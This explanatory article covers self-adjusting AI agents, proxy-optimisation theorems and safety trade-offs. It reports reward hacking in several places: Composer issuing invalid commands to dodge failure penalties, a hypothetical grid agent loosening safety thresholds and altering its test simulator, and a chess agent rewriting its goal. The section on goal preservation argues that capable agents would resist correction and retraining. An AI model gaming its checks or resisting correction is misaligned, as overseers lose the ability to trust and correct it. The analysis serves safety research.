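# Self-adjusting AI systems and the unintended trade-offs between their desirable properties

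## What a self-adjusting system changes, and what is expected of it

A self-adjusting AI system changes its later behaviour in response to its own outputs, experience or feedback. Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training it on a great deal of writing. Developers often turn the model into an agent, a system that works towards a goal in steps, keeps notes and operates other software. An agent that carries nothing over from one job to the next repeats its mistakes, so researchers and companies have begun to build agents that change with use.

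These changes are hard to supervise because developers usually steer them by one measure, such as the share of tasks the agent completes. Users also want the agent to keep their data private and refuse dangerous requests, and a change that raises the completion rate can unintentionally make it worse at either.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts a change in behaviour as self-adjustment only if the change arises from the agent's own experience and persists, and the agent can explore or learn on its own initiative. A chatbot that answers in French for the rest of one conversation because its user asked does not qualify, since the change ends with the conversation. An update is a single change that outlasts the task that caused it.

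### The four components

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sorts the changeable parts of an agent into weights, memory, tools and workflow. A phone keyboard that retrains its small prediction model on its owner's typing changes its weights, and the owner cannot open a file and read what changed. Memory is text or data that the system stores and consults later, as when a personal assistant notes that its user is a vegetarian and stops suggesting steakhouses. Tools are programs the agent can run. An office agent might write a short script that turns bank statements into a spreadsheet, save it and reuse it every month. The workflow is the order of steps and, where several models work together, how they divide the work. Booking software changes its workflow if, after two failed bookings, it starts checking passport rules before it looks for flights.

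Content can pass from a conversation into an agent's memory, and from there into its workflow rules. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same content may be harmless in a passing conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory, and more dangerous still as a workflow rule. Suppose a manager tells a customer-service agent to refund one caller without a receipt. In that conversation, the refund is a favour to one person. If the agent stores the instruction in memory, it may treat it as a precedent for other callers. If the instruction then becomes a workflow rule, it works as company policy, even though nobody at the company adopted it.

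### The update loop

Shao and colleagues write the process as a loop:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ is all four components of the agent's changeable state at task i, and θᵢ₊₁ is that state afterwards. (Many machine-learning texts use θ for the weights alone.) The trajectory τᵢ is the record of the task as alternating situations and actions, from the starting situation to the end. The feedback rᵢ may come from outside, such as a customer's rating, or from the agent's own critique of its work. The function f turns these three inputs into a new state, and it may change only one component.

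Designers choose f to maximize the sum over all tasks of a utility u(τᵢ, rᵢ), which typically scores performance. Nothing in the loop protects a property that u leaves out. For example, a service agent that stores its past cases might give refunds to customers who ask for them and receive good ratings in return. After enough such cases, its memory links refunds with good ratings, and the agent begins to offer refunds to customers who never asked for one, even though each pass through the loop worked as designed. Shao and colleagues call self-driven change that leads to unintended harm "misevolution".

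The letter f stands for several steps, which Chen and colleagues separate. A mechanism first proposes candidate updates from the trajectory and the feedback. A selection rule then picks one of them, or none, using an estimate of usefulness and whatever evidence of safety and permission the designers require. Finally, an operator commits the chosen update to the agent's state, or revises, ignores or quarantines it. Systems that look alike from the outside can differ in which party carries out each step.

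### Who makes the change

Sometimes the system selects its own updates. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduces an example called dreaming, released as a research preview. Dreaming is a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memory. The customer chooses whether the new memory takes effect automatically or waits for a person to review it and decide what to commit. This setting determines how much of the loop runs without human judgement, since under the automatic option the software proposes, selects and commits the changes itself.

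In other cases developers retrain the system on user feedback. Cursor does this with Composer, the model in its code editor. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into reward signals, and uses these to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. The training data comes from the model's own behaviour, but the developers wrote the reward and control the release.

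Developers may also replace the system with another one. The successor usually differs from its predecessor in several respects at once, including its training data and design, so if it is less fair, the cause can't be traced to a single update. Comparing two separate models therefore reveals little about the effects of self-adjustment. AI assistance in development has somewhat blurred the line between replacement and self-adjustment. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. The old model helps build the new one, but its own weights don't change.

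Gao and colleagues draw the line according to whether the autonomy lies with the agent or with engineers who curate data and schedule updates. They add that fully autonomous self-evolution is an aspiration and that most existing systems fall short of it.

### Do deployed models change their own weights?

Most language models in use at the end of 2026 still do not appear to adjust their own weights. Chen and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe deployed models as largely static, with weights that do not change automatically in response to new interactions. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) likewise argues that existing models cannot effectively move what they pick up in use into long-term storage. It proposes an offline phase in which a model transfers recent information into its weights and then rehearses on data it generates. According to Search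 Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the experiments used open models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights, and Google, which employs two of the paper's three researchers, has made no statement about putting the method into a product.

The most radical exception so far is a laboratory experiment. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers on practice mathematics problems, and a workspace with the usual training methods switched off. The model wrote new values directly and tested itself with them. Its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. Among smaller models in the same family, the 2-billion version made no edit, the 4-billion version withdrew edits that had left it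 unable to solve any problems, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues say that over eight sessions the accuracy of the model in use only rose, but each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports three submitted edits and five withdrawals, with one of the three gains too small to distinguish from chance. The newspaper had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026, and the work had not passed peer review.

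However, a company could change weights between named releases without telling anyone, so the absence of an announced case is weak evidence that none exists. "Fixed weights" can also mean fixed for a very short time, since Composer's users may use several versions in a day. Memory, tools and workflow, by contrast, already change in products on the market without any change to the weights.

### What people expect of the system

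The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard American reference on what makes an AI system trustworthy. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* defines most of the properties below. The framework prescribes no particular tests, so the measures in the right-hand column are common choices from research practice.

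| Property | What people expect | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs | Show people its explanations, then count how often they correctly predict its answer to a new case |
| Privacy | The system does not expose personal facts against people's wishes | The success rate of membership inference (explained below) |
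| Fairness | Harmful bias does not decide how the system treats people | The gap between groups in error rates, such as the share of sound loan applications it rejects |
| Robustness | Performance holds up in a variety of circumstances | The loss of accuracy when testers misspell, reword or otherwise disturb the input |
| Safety | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | The refusal rate: the share of harmful requests it declines |
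| Truthfulness | What the system asserts is true | The share of true answers to questions on which many people hold a false belief |

Truthfulness is not on NIST's own list. The nearest entry there is accuracy, which NIST treats as part of being valid and reliable.

Each of these measures is narrower than the property it stands for. A system that declines every request has a perfect refusal rate but is useless. Testers often also report the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the system carries out. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a system may neither refuse a harmful request nor carry it out. On fairness, NIST observes that predictions may be somewhat balanced across demographic groups while the system remains inaccessible to people with disabilities. NIST is also revising the framework that lists these properties, after the White House directed it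 in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

### Membership inference and differential privacy

Privacy has both a standard attack, called membership inference, and a mathematical guarantee. The attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the system's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis. The simplest version of the attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. The attacker submits the record and guesses "member" if the model's confidence is above some threshold. On a test set that is half members and half outsiders, blind guessing is right 50% of the time, so accuracy reliably above that indicates leakage. But an attack with low overall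 accuracy may still identify a few unusual people with near certainty.

Differential privacy limits such attacks in advance. Let M be a randomised procedure, for instance a way of training a model that adds noise to each step. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private (the Greek letter is epsilon) if, for every such D, D′ and S,

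Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. At ε = 0 the person's data has no influence. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, at ε = 1 about 2.7, and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000. ε also limits membership inference. An attacker who starts with even odds can become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure that a person was in the data, which is 73% for ε = 1 and over 99.9% for ε = 8. A large ε therefore guarantees very little. Many practical schemes also add a small term δ to the right-hand side, which loosens the limit slightly.

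The guarantee weakens with repeated updates. If ten updates each use the same person's record with ε = 0.5, the simplest accounting rule adds them to a total of 5, and the factor grows from 1.6 to 148. More refined accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows. The guarantee also covers only the procedure that adds the noise, so it does not stop an agent whose weights came from private training from copying a user's sentence word for word into its memory.

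### Trade-offs, side effects and drift

NIST acknowledges that the properties can conflict. It says that "tradeoffs may emerge between optimizing for interpretability and achieving privacy", and fuller explanations do give an attacker more information to use. NIST says accuracy and interpretability may also conflict, and that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which affects fairness. It presents these conflicts as possibilities and offers no proof that any pair of properties must conflict. It also says that analyzing a trade-off cannot settle how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake.

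Two properties trade off when, with the means available, one can improve only if the other gets worse. A single update that improves one and worsens the other is not enough to show this, because every available update that would have brought the gain without the loss has to be ruled out. Further debugging will not remove a real trade-off. Someone with the authority to do so has to decide how much of one property to give up for the other, or change the means, for example by collecting more data.

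A side effect is a change in a property that the update was not meant to alter, and many side effects are avoidable. In a clear case described by Jackson and colleagues, Composer's training originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty for failing. Good coding doesn't require invalid commands, so the developers faced no trade-off when they corrected the reward to count them as failures. Developers can remedy an avoidable side effect by repairing or rejecting the update, and it would be a mistake to describe the side effect as necessary for progress.

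Drift is movement away from the originally approved behaviour over a series of updates, each of which may look acceptable. Suppose a tester approves any new version whose refusal rate is at most one percentage point below that of the previous version. Twenty approvals can take the rate from 98% to 78% with every test passed. Composer showed a similar tendency when it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking one such question is often good behaviour, but the developers found through monitoring that the rate of edits would have kept falling, so they changed the reward. Chen and colleagues suggest that selection that rewards local success can cause drift by retaining updates whose safety assumptions do not hold elsewhere. They add that usefulness and safety need not be opposed.

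Drift can consist of avoidable side effects, trade-offs nobody knew they were making, or both. Repairing the latest update does not undo the drift, because that update may account for only a small part of it. The tester has to keep the approved baseline version, compare every later version with its immediate predecessor and with the baseline, and be able to restore the baseline.

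## Theory: why improving a measured property can worsen an unmeasured one

Updates that improve a measured property can gradually weaken an unmeasured one when both depend on the same limited effort. Economists analysed this problem in employment contracts long before AI researchers did. The main result in AI research is a theorem about when the losses must eventually outweigh the gains. An invented example with small numbers illustrates most of it.

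### The help-desk example

Suppose a help-desk assistant can spend 10 units of effort, such as computing time, on each question. It spends x units explaining its answer and y units protecting privacy, such as by checking the reply for other customers' details. The developers measure only the explanations, which they score as √x, but the assistant's true value to customers is √x + √y. The square roots represent diminishing returns. For example, the first unit of checking catches the obvious leaks, while the ninth catches very little.

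| Explanation effort x | Privacy effort y | Explanation score √x | True value √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An update that moves x from 1 to 5 raises both the score and the true value. A further update from 5 to 10 raises the score again but leaves customers worse off than they were at the start. The developers see the score rise both times. Moving one more unit to explanations adds 0.41 to their score and takes 0.17 from privacy when x is 1, but adds only 0.16 and takes 1.00 when x is 9.

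The turning point depends on how much privacy matters. If privacy counts double, so that true value is √x + 2√y, the best split is x = 2 and y = 8, and the update that raises x from 1 to 5 lowers true value from 7.00 to 6.71. The same update, with the same gain in score, can therefore help one company's customers and harm another's.

### The incomplete-proxy theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version. In its model, people value L attributes, and a state s lists the amount of each. People's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so giving up some of one always makes room for more of another. Each attribute has a lower bound. A machine receives a proxy, a function that rises with J of the attributes and leaves out the rest. It changes the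 state gradually and, given unlimited time, pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

In the help-desk case, L is 2, J is 1, the constraint is x + y − 10 ≤ 0, and both lower bounds are zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have in mind a machine that changes the world, but the attributes can also be properties of an AI system and the steps can be updates to it, as long as those updates raise the proxy.

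Their first result is that if the process settles in some state, every attribute omitted from the proxy has reached its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the machine could lower it slightly, use the room this creates to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy value, so the process would not have settled. This is why the assistant ends up putting no effort into privacy.

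The main theorem gives a condition under which this outcome is bad for people. It concerns the set of possible states worth at least u, where u is any level of utility, however low. The condition is that this set is compact, which loosely means that pushing the attributes far enough in any direction makes the state either impossible or worth less than u. If so, full optimisation of the proxy brings utility down to u or below, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any continuous proxy that rises with its own attributes, from any starting state and with any method of optimisation.

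The proof uses the same small swap. Compactness guarantees that some state s* has the highest proxy value among the possible states worth at least u. Taking a little from an omitted attribute of s* and adding a little to an attribute in the proxy gives another possible state with a higher proxy value. That state must be worth less than u, because no possible state worth u or more has a higher proxy value than s*. A machine that maximizes the proxy must therefore reach a state with a higher proxy value than s*, and every such state is worth less than u.

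The result requires diminishing returns or something like them. If the assistant's true value were x + y, every full split of the ten units would be worth 10, so moving effort between the two attributes would not change the value. In the theorem's terms, the set of acceptable states would not be compact, because one attribute could rise forever while the other fell at the same rate.

The condition on lower bounds matters just as much. Losses can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can keep getting worse, as when every leak adds to the harm already done. The assistant's privacy effort cannot go below zero, so an assistant that uses all its effort is never worth less than 3.16. Full optimisation may even leave customers better off. For example, an assistant that starts with x = 1, y = 1 and eight idle units rises in value from 2.00 to 3.16 when all ten units go into explanations.

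The theorem also describes where optimisation ends, but real updates stop earlier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimising a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement quality produces real gains at first, then a plateau and a decline, and every other pair of attributes also ends in a loss. A developer therefore has good reason to expect a turning point, but can't tell from the theorem whether the next update comes before or after it.

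### Employees with several tasks

The same structure appears in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a paper on how employers should pay people whose jobs have several parts. One of its examples is a dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Critics expected teachers to drop work on curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

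In the model an employee divides effort between tasks, at a personal cost that depends on the whole mix, and the employer can reward only what it can measure. Suppose that the school can measure basic skills but not thinking skills, and that the teacher is indifferent to risk. The best reward for a unit of measured performance is then

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, from the teacher's cost function, is how much effort on thinking skills each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. If B₁ is 4, B₂ is 6 and the ratio is 0.5, the reward should be 4 − (6 × 0.5) = 1. A school that overlooked the displacement would set it at 4. If the two kinds of teaching instead support each other, so that the ratio is −0.5, the reward should be 4 + (6 × 0.5) = 7.

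Sometimes it is best not to reward the measured property at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home-repair contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot, on a job that is worthless without care. A bonus for finishing on time would make the contractor focus entirely on speed, so the homeowner should pay a fixed sum. A fixed sum works because the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how the homeowner divides that work between speed and care.

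Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine has no such goodwill, since only the proxy affects what it does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already made the link to AI explicit in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They note that a designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is really two: getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room.

Trained models may lie somewhere between the contractor and the machine. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that an AI agent acts partly on its evaluation and partly on goals it has absorbed from its designers. The evaluation has weight λ in the agent's behaviour, so an unmeasured property gets only 1 − λ of its proper weight. If λ is one half in the help-desk case, and the score weights explanations correctly, the assistant chooses x = 8 and y = 2, for a true value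 of 4.24. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent always puts too little effort into what the evaluation omits. They conclude that reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted, is not a correctable bug. But their proof compares the agent's allocation with the best possible one, so it doesn't show whether any given update makes things worse. In the help-desk case, 4.24 is below the best possible value of 4.47 but above the 4.00 at which the assistant started.

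### The Pareto frontier

A combination of properties is on the Pareto frontier if no available change can improve one of them without worsening another. For the assistant, every split that uses all ten units is on the frontier. A split that leaves units unused is below it, and both properties can still be improved. For example, if x and y are both 3, four units are unused, and explanations and privacy each contribute 1.73. Adding two of the unused units to each raises both contributions to 2.24.

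Suppose an update takes the assistant from 3 and 3 to x = 6 and y = 2. Explanations improve to 2.45 and privacy falls to 1.41. The fall in privacy is an avoidable side effect rather than a trade-off, because two units are still idle. Assigning them to privacy gives x = 6 and y = 4, which leaves explanations unchanged and raises the privacy contribution to 2.00, higher than before the update.

To establish a trade-off, a researcher has to show that the system was on the frontier. Nobody can count a real system's effort in exact units, so in practice the best estimate of the frontier comes from the best versions anyone has built. A new method can also move the frontier. If a new privacy check does the same work with half the effort, the system can reach combinations of property levels that were previously out of reach.

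The frontier does not show which combination is best either. All three rows of the help-desk table are on it, including the one with no privacy protection.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem relies on the properties sharing a limit. If the company runs the privacy check on a separate computer with its own budget, x can rise from 1 to 10 while y stays at 9, and true value rises from 4.00 to 6.16. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend that firms give easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to a colleague, so that a strong incentive for one set cannot pull effort away from the other. They add that this may be impossible where the worker can always trade care for speed within the same task. Explanations can raise a similar difficulty, because a fuller explanation may itself contain a customer's details. The shared limit is then what the reply can safely contain, which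 extra computing does not change.

Improving a measured property can harm an unmeasured one even when no effort moves from one to the other. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. In this example, most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

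Marklund and colleagues prove that a fixed objective based on outcomes needs a great deal of information about people's preferences to be safe for a very capable agent. The designer has to identify safe outcomes, and enough alternatives in case the agent cannot attain the first ones. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other or, in an extended version, of any outside its own cluster. They doubt that generalisation would remove the problem. But people's preferences are surely more regular than either version allows, so the requirement may be overstated. They also prove that with limited optimisation a suitable proxy can do good even if it carries little information, much as the assistant's first update did.

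When properties support each other, the conflict between them weakens and can disappear. Suppose that tracing the sources for an explanation also uncovers leaks, so that each unit of x protects privacy a quarter as much as a unit of y. True value now peaks at 4.83, when x is about 7.6, and falls only to 4.74 when x reaches 10. If each unit of x protects privacy half as much as a unit of y, true value keeps rising until x reaches 10, where it is 5.40, and maximising the explanation score is the best policy. Wang and Huang argue that correlation between properties reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it so long as the correlation is imperfect. The second case shows that this is too strong, because spending everything on explanations is best for customers even though privacy effort would still help. Properties also support each other in practice. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*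 (Cresswell, 2025) reviews many measured conflicts between desirable properties but also cites interventions that help both fairness and robustness.

Real scores often mismeasure even the property they are meant to measure, and the error may or may not matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks every option correctly, so optimising it does no damage. It also cites an experiment in which a revised prompt raised a score for a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating vocabulary, while the system identified defects no more precisely. According to an analysis in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), extreme errors are the most dangerous. The highest-scoring versions are still good if large overestimates are rare, but if these are common enough relative to real differences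 in quality, the highest scores come mainly from errors and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful.

Developers can also revise the proxy as they go. If they review the assistant after every unit of effort it moves, they can reward explanations until x reaches 5 and then stop. If they let it move five units between reviews, it may go from x = 4 to x = 9, and true value falls from 4.45 to 4.00 before anyone looks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent revision guarantees improvement, up to the point where the most valuable attributes matter equally, if three conditions hold:

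- The machine takes from an omitted attribute only to benefit the proxy, and destroys nothing needlessly.
- It changes the state slowly compared with the interval between reviews.
- At each review, people know which attributes matter most at that moment and put those in the proxy.

Without the first condition, the machine might sacrifice a great deal of privacy for negligibly better explanations, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Cursor's developers could correct Composer's reward because they noticed that the model was putting off edits. A privacy leak may go unnoticed for months, and reviewing the system every few hours does not help if the reviewers cannot see the loss.

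### Constraints, and what they leave out

The main reply to the theorem is constrained optimisation, which means raising the score as far as possible while keeping other named properties above set minimums. For the assistant, this means maximising √x subject to x + y ≤ 10 and y ≥ 4. The solution is x = 6 and y = 4, which gives a true value of 4.45. This is close to the best possible value of 4.47 and far above the 3.16 that results without the minimum.

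The developers can do well without knowing exactly how much privacy is worth compared with explanations, because any minimum from 2 to 8 gives a true value of at least 4.24. But they should not expect the assistant to stay above the minimum. It started with nine units of privacy effort, and optimisation moved five of them to explanations because the rule allowed it.

A stricter rule keeps every omitted property unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility. But the rule prevents beneficial trade-offs. With x = 1, y = 9 and no idle effort, the assistant could not improve its explanations at all, even though customers would gain from the change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also regard the rule as difficult to implement, because the machine must leave alone a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

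Some constraints protect a property without anyone having to measure it. Employers often forbid personal phone calls at work because a complete ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", and that employers should restrict outside activities most where performance is hard to measure. Similarly, if the help-desk assistant had no access to other customers' records, it couldn't leak them, and nobody would have to score its privacy protection.

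But a constraint protects only the properties that developers specify. Suppose the ten units also have to cover z, the effort the assistant puts into understanding customers who write in a second language, and true value is √x + √y + √z. The assistant starts with x = 1, y = 4 and z = 5, for a true value of 5.24. The developers maximise the explanation score and require y to stay at 4 or above. The assistant ends with x = 6, y = 4 and z = 0, and true value falls to 4.45. Its explanations have improved and its privacy protection is intact, but customers who write in a second language get much worse service. The swap in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof applies to z just as it did to y.

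Naming z would fix this case, and Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but they object that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Chen and colleagues make a related point about the checks an update must pass before a self-adjusting agent adopts it. Passing shows that the update complies with the controls in place at that step, but those controls may omit some of what users or the system require. Naming a property may also fail to protect it if the agent can influence how it is measured, as with the altered grid simulator.

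If Wang and Huang are right about tools, the list of properties to test is likely to grow faster than developers can test them. Each tool adds at least one property, namely whether the agent uses it correctly, and each pair of interacting tools adds at least one more. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of properties evaluated shrinks towards zero. This assumes that a fixed fraction of pairs interact in ways that need a separate check. It also counts a trivial property the same as a vital one, so coverage of the important properties may fall much less. An agent that writes and keeps its own tools still adds to the list each time it saves one, and its developers may not know there is anything new to test.

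## Theory: what can be proved about systems that change themselves

A stricter safeguard than testing each update is to let a system change itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, that works this way.

### Proof before change

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world, for example by answering customers, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms, which are formal statements taken as true. They describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function that scores its future success. The machine tries out candidate rewrites of its own code until it can prove, for one of them, that

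u(rewrite now) > u(carry on as before)

Here u is typically the machine's expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. Once the machine has the proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

Carrying on as before includes searching for other rewrites, so the right-hand side includes the value of anything better the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine adopts is globally optimal, in the sense that adopting it is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The proof also covers later rewrites, because a change that led to destructive ones would have a lower expected utility. These results assume that the axioms are consistent. If the axioms are consistent but wrong about the environment, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

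A Gödel machine has to ignore any rewrite of itself that it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would miss some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss those whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to prove that making a rewrite has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility. This may be easy for a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine. But it is hard to imagine axioms precise enough to prove which of two ways of answering customers will please them more.

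The proof covers only what the utility function includes. Suppose the help-desk assistant from the previous section is a Gödel machine whose utility counts explanation scores and computing costs. Checking replies for other customers' details takes computing time and doesn't raise the scores, so the machine could prove that it should delete the check. The proof would be valid, and a faster computer would only find it sooner. Schmidhuber also allows a weaker test, under which the machine may adopt any rewrite that provably does not lower utility. It could then delete the check even if the check added nothing to computing costs. The machine may also change its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one, so it has no reason to add privacy as a goal in itself.

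### Checking a change against a model

Engineers of self-adaptive software, which changes its own settings when conditions change, settle for a more modest guarantee. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called ENTRUST for building such software. A controller monitors the system, analyses whether it still meets its requirements, plans a new configuration and puts it into effect. The controller checks possible configurations against an explicit mathematical model while the system is running.

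One example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, while its sensors use at most 120 joules. The controller can change the vehicle's speed and switch sensors on or off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sensor takes 5 measurements a second, 80% of them are accurate, and each uses 3 joules. At 2 metres a second, the vehicle takes 25 measurements in 10 metres, of which 20 are accurate, and uses 75 joules. If the sensor slows to 4 measurements a second, the vehicle gets only 16 accurate measurements in 10 metres. The controller can calculate in advance that slowing to 1.6 metres a second would restore the 20 accurate measurements for the same 75 joules, provided accuracy does not fall. If it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, it stops the vehicle.

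The guarantee depends on the model and the requirements. ENTRUST assumes the requirements are correct, so it does not protect anything the engineers left out of them. Weyns and Iftikhar (2019), in *ActivFORMS*, apply a related method to a sensor network that monitors buildings. They warn that the choice of configuration is only as good as the models behind it, and also recommend testing. Their method also needs a limited number of configurations, engineers who know the system well enough to model it, and known or measurable probabilities for whatever is uncertain.

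No manageable model connects a change in a neural network's weights to the property people care about, even though anyone who has the weights can compute the network's output for any input. The formula for the vehicle's measurements per 10 metres includes its speed, but no comparable formula gives the probability that a language model will reveal a customer's address after an update has slightly changed all of its weights. There are far too many possible settings to list, and no engineer chose the individual values or knows what users will ask next month. Developers therefore test the changed model on a sample of questions, which provides evidence about those questions and others like them.

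The engineers' approach is still useful for the parts of an agent outside the network. For example, developers can check a new workflow against a rule that no payment goes out without a person's approval. They can also copy the vehicle's stopping rule by returning to the baseline version whenever they lack adequate evidence that a new version is safe.

### Which agents keep their goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to rewrite its own goals would protect them rather than choose easier ones, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gave a formal argument that, under some common assumptions, agents able to change their utility functions will not choose to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and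 colleagues, 2016) showed that whether an agent would make such a change depends on how it evaluates the future.

At every step, the agent in the model chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. In one example, a chess-playing agent that is rewarded for winning discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns the maximum value, 1, whatever happens on the board.

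Suppose the agent currently wins 60% of its games. A win is worth 1, and each game counts for 90% as much as the one before, so winning every game from now on would be worth 10. After the rewrite, the agent has no reason to play well and wins 1% of its games. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the games after the rewrite as follows.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value if it keeps its goal | Value if it rewrites its goal | What it does |
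|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, as if its behaviour could not change | 6 | 6 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | By its current goal, allowing for its changed behaviour | 6 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

Their main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good according to its original utility function. The agent gives every observation some probability, so adopting a policy that would act worse after any possible observation would lower its expected utility today, and an optimal agent would not do it. The same argument applies at every later step. Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues cover all optimal policies and show that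 these may still make changes, but only ones that are harmless by the original utility function, which may omit privacy.

The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows exactly how its actions will change it, and that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to the modification itself. The theorem would not apply if developers inspected agents' goals and switched off agents with unwelcome goals, because an agent might then serve its old goal best by giving it up. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

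The strongest argument for expecting agents to preserve their goals requires much weaker assumptions than the theorem. An agent only has to foresee that a change would make its future self do less for its present goal, and have some way to avoid the change. It doesn't have to be perfectly rational or want to survive for its own sake. Developers are trying to give agents better foresight and more ways to act, so more capable agents should meet both conditions more often. An agent with a reason not to make such a change to itself has the same reason to prevent its developers from making it through retraining.

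Everitt and colleagues therefore expect a realistic agent to resist if its designers want to correct a wrongly specified utility function. A help-desk assistant that pursued explanation scores in this way would try to avoid an update that made it protect privacy. But their model includes only changes the agent makes to itself, so it is plausible, but not proved by the theorem, that the agent would resist changes made by other people.

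### Do systems trained by feedback meet the premises?

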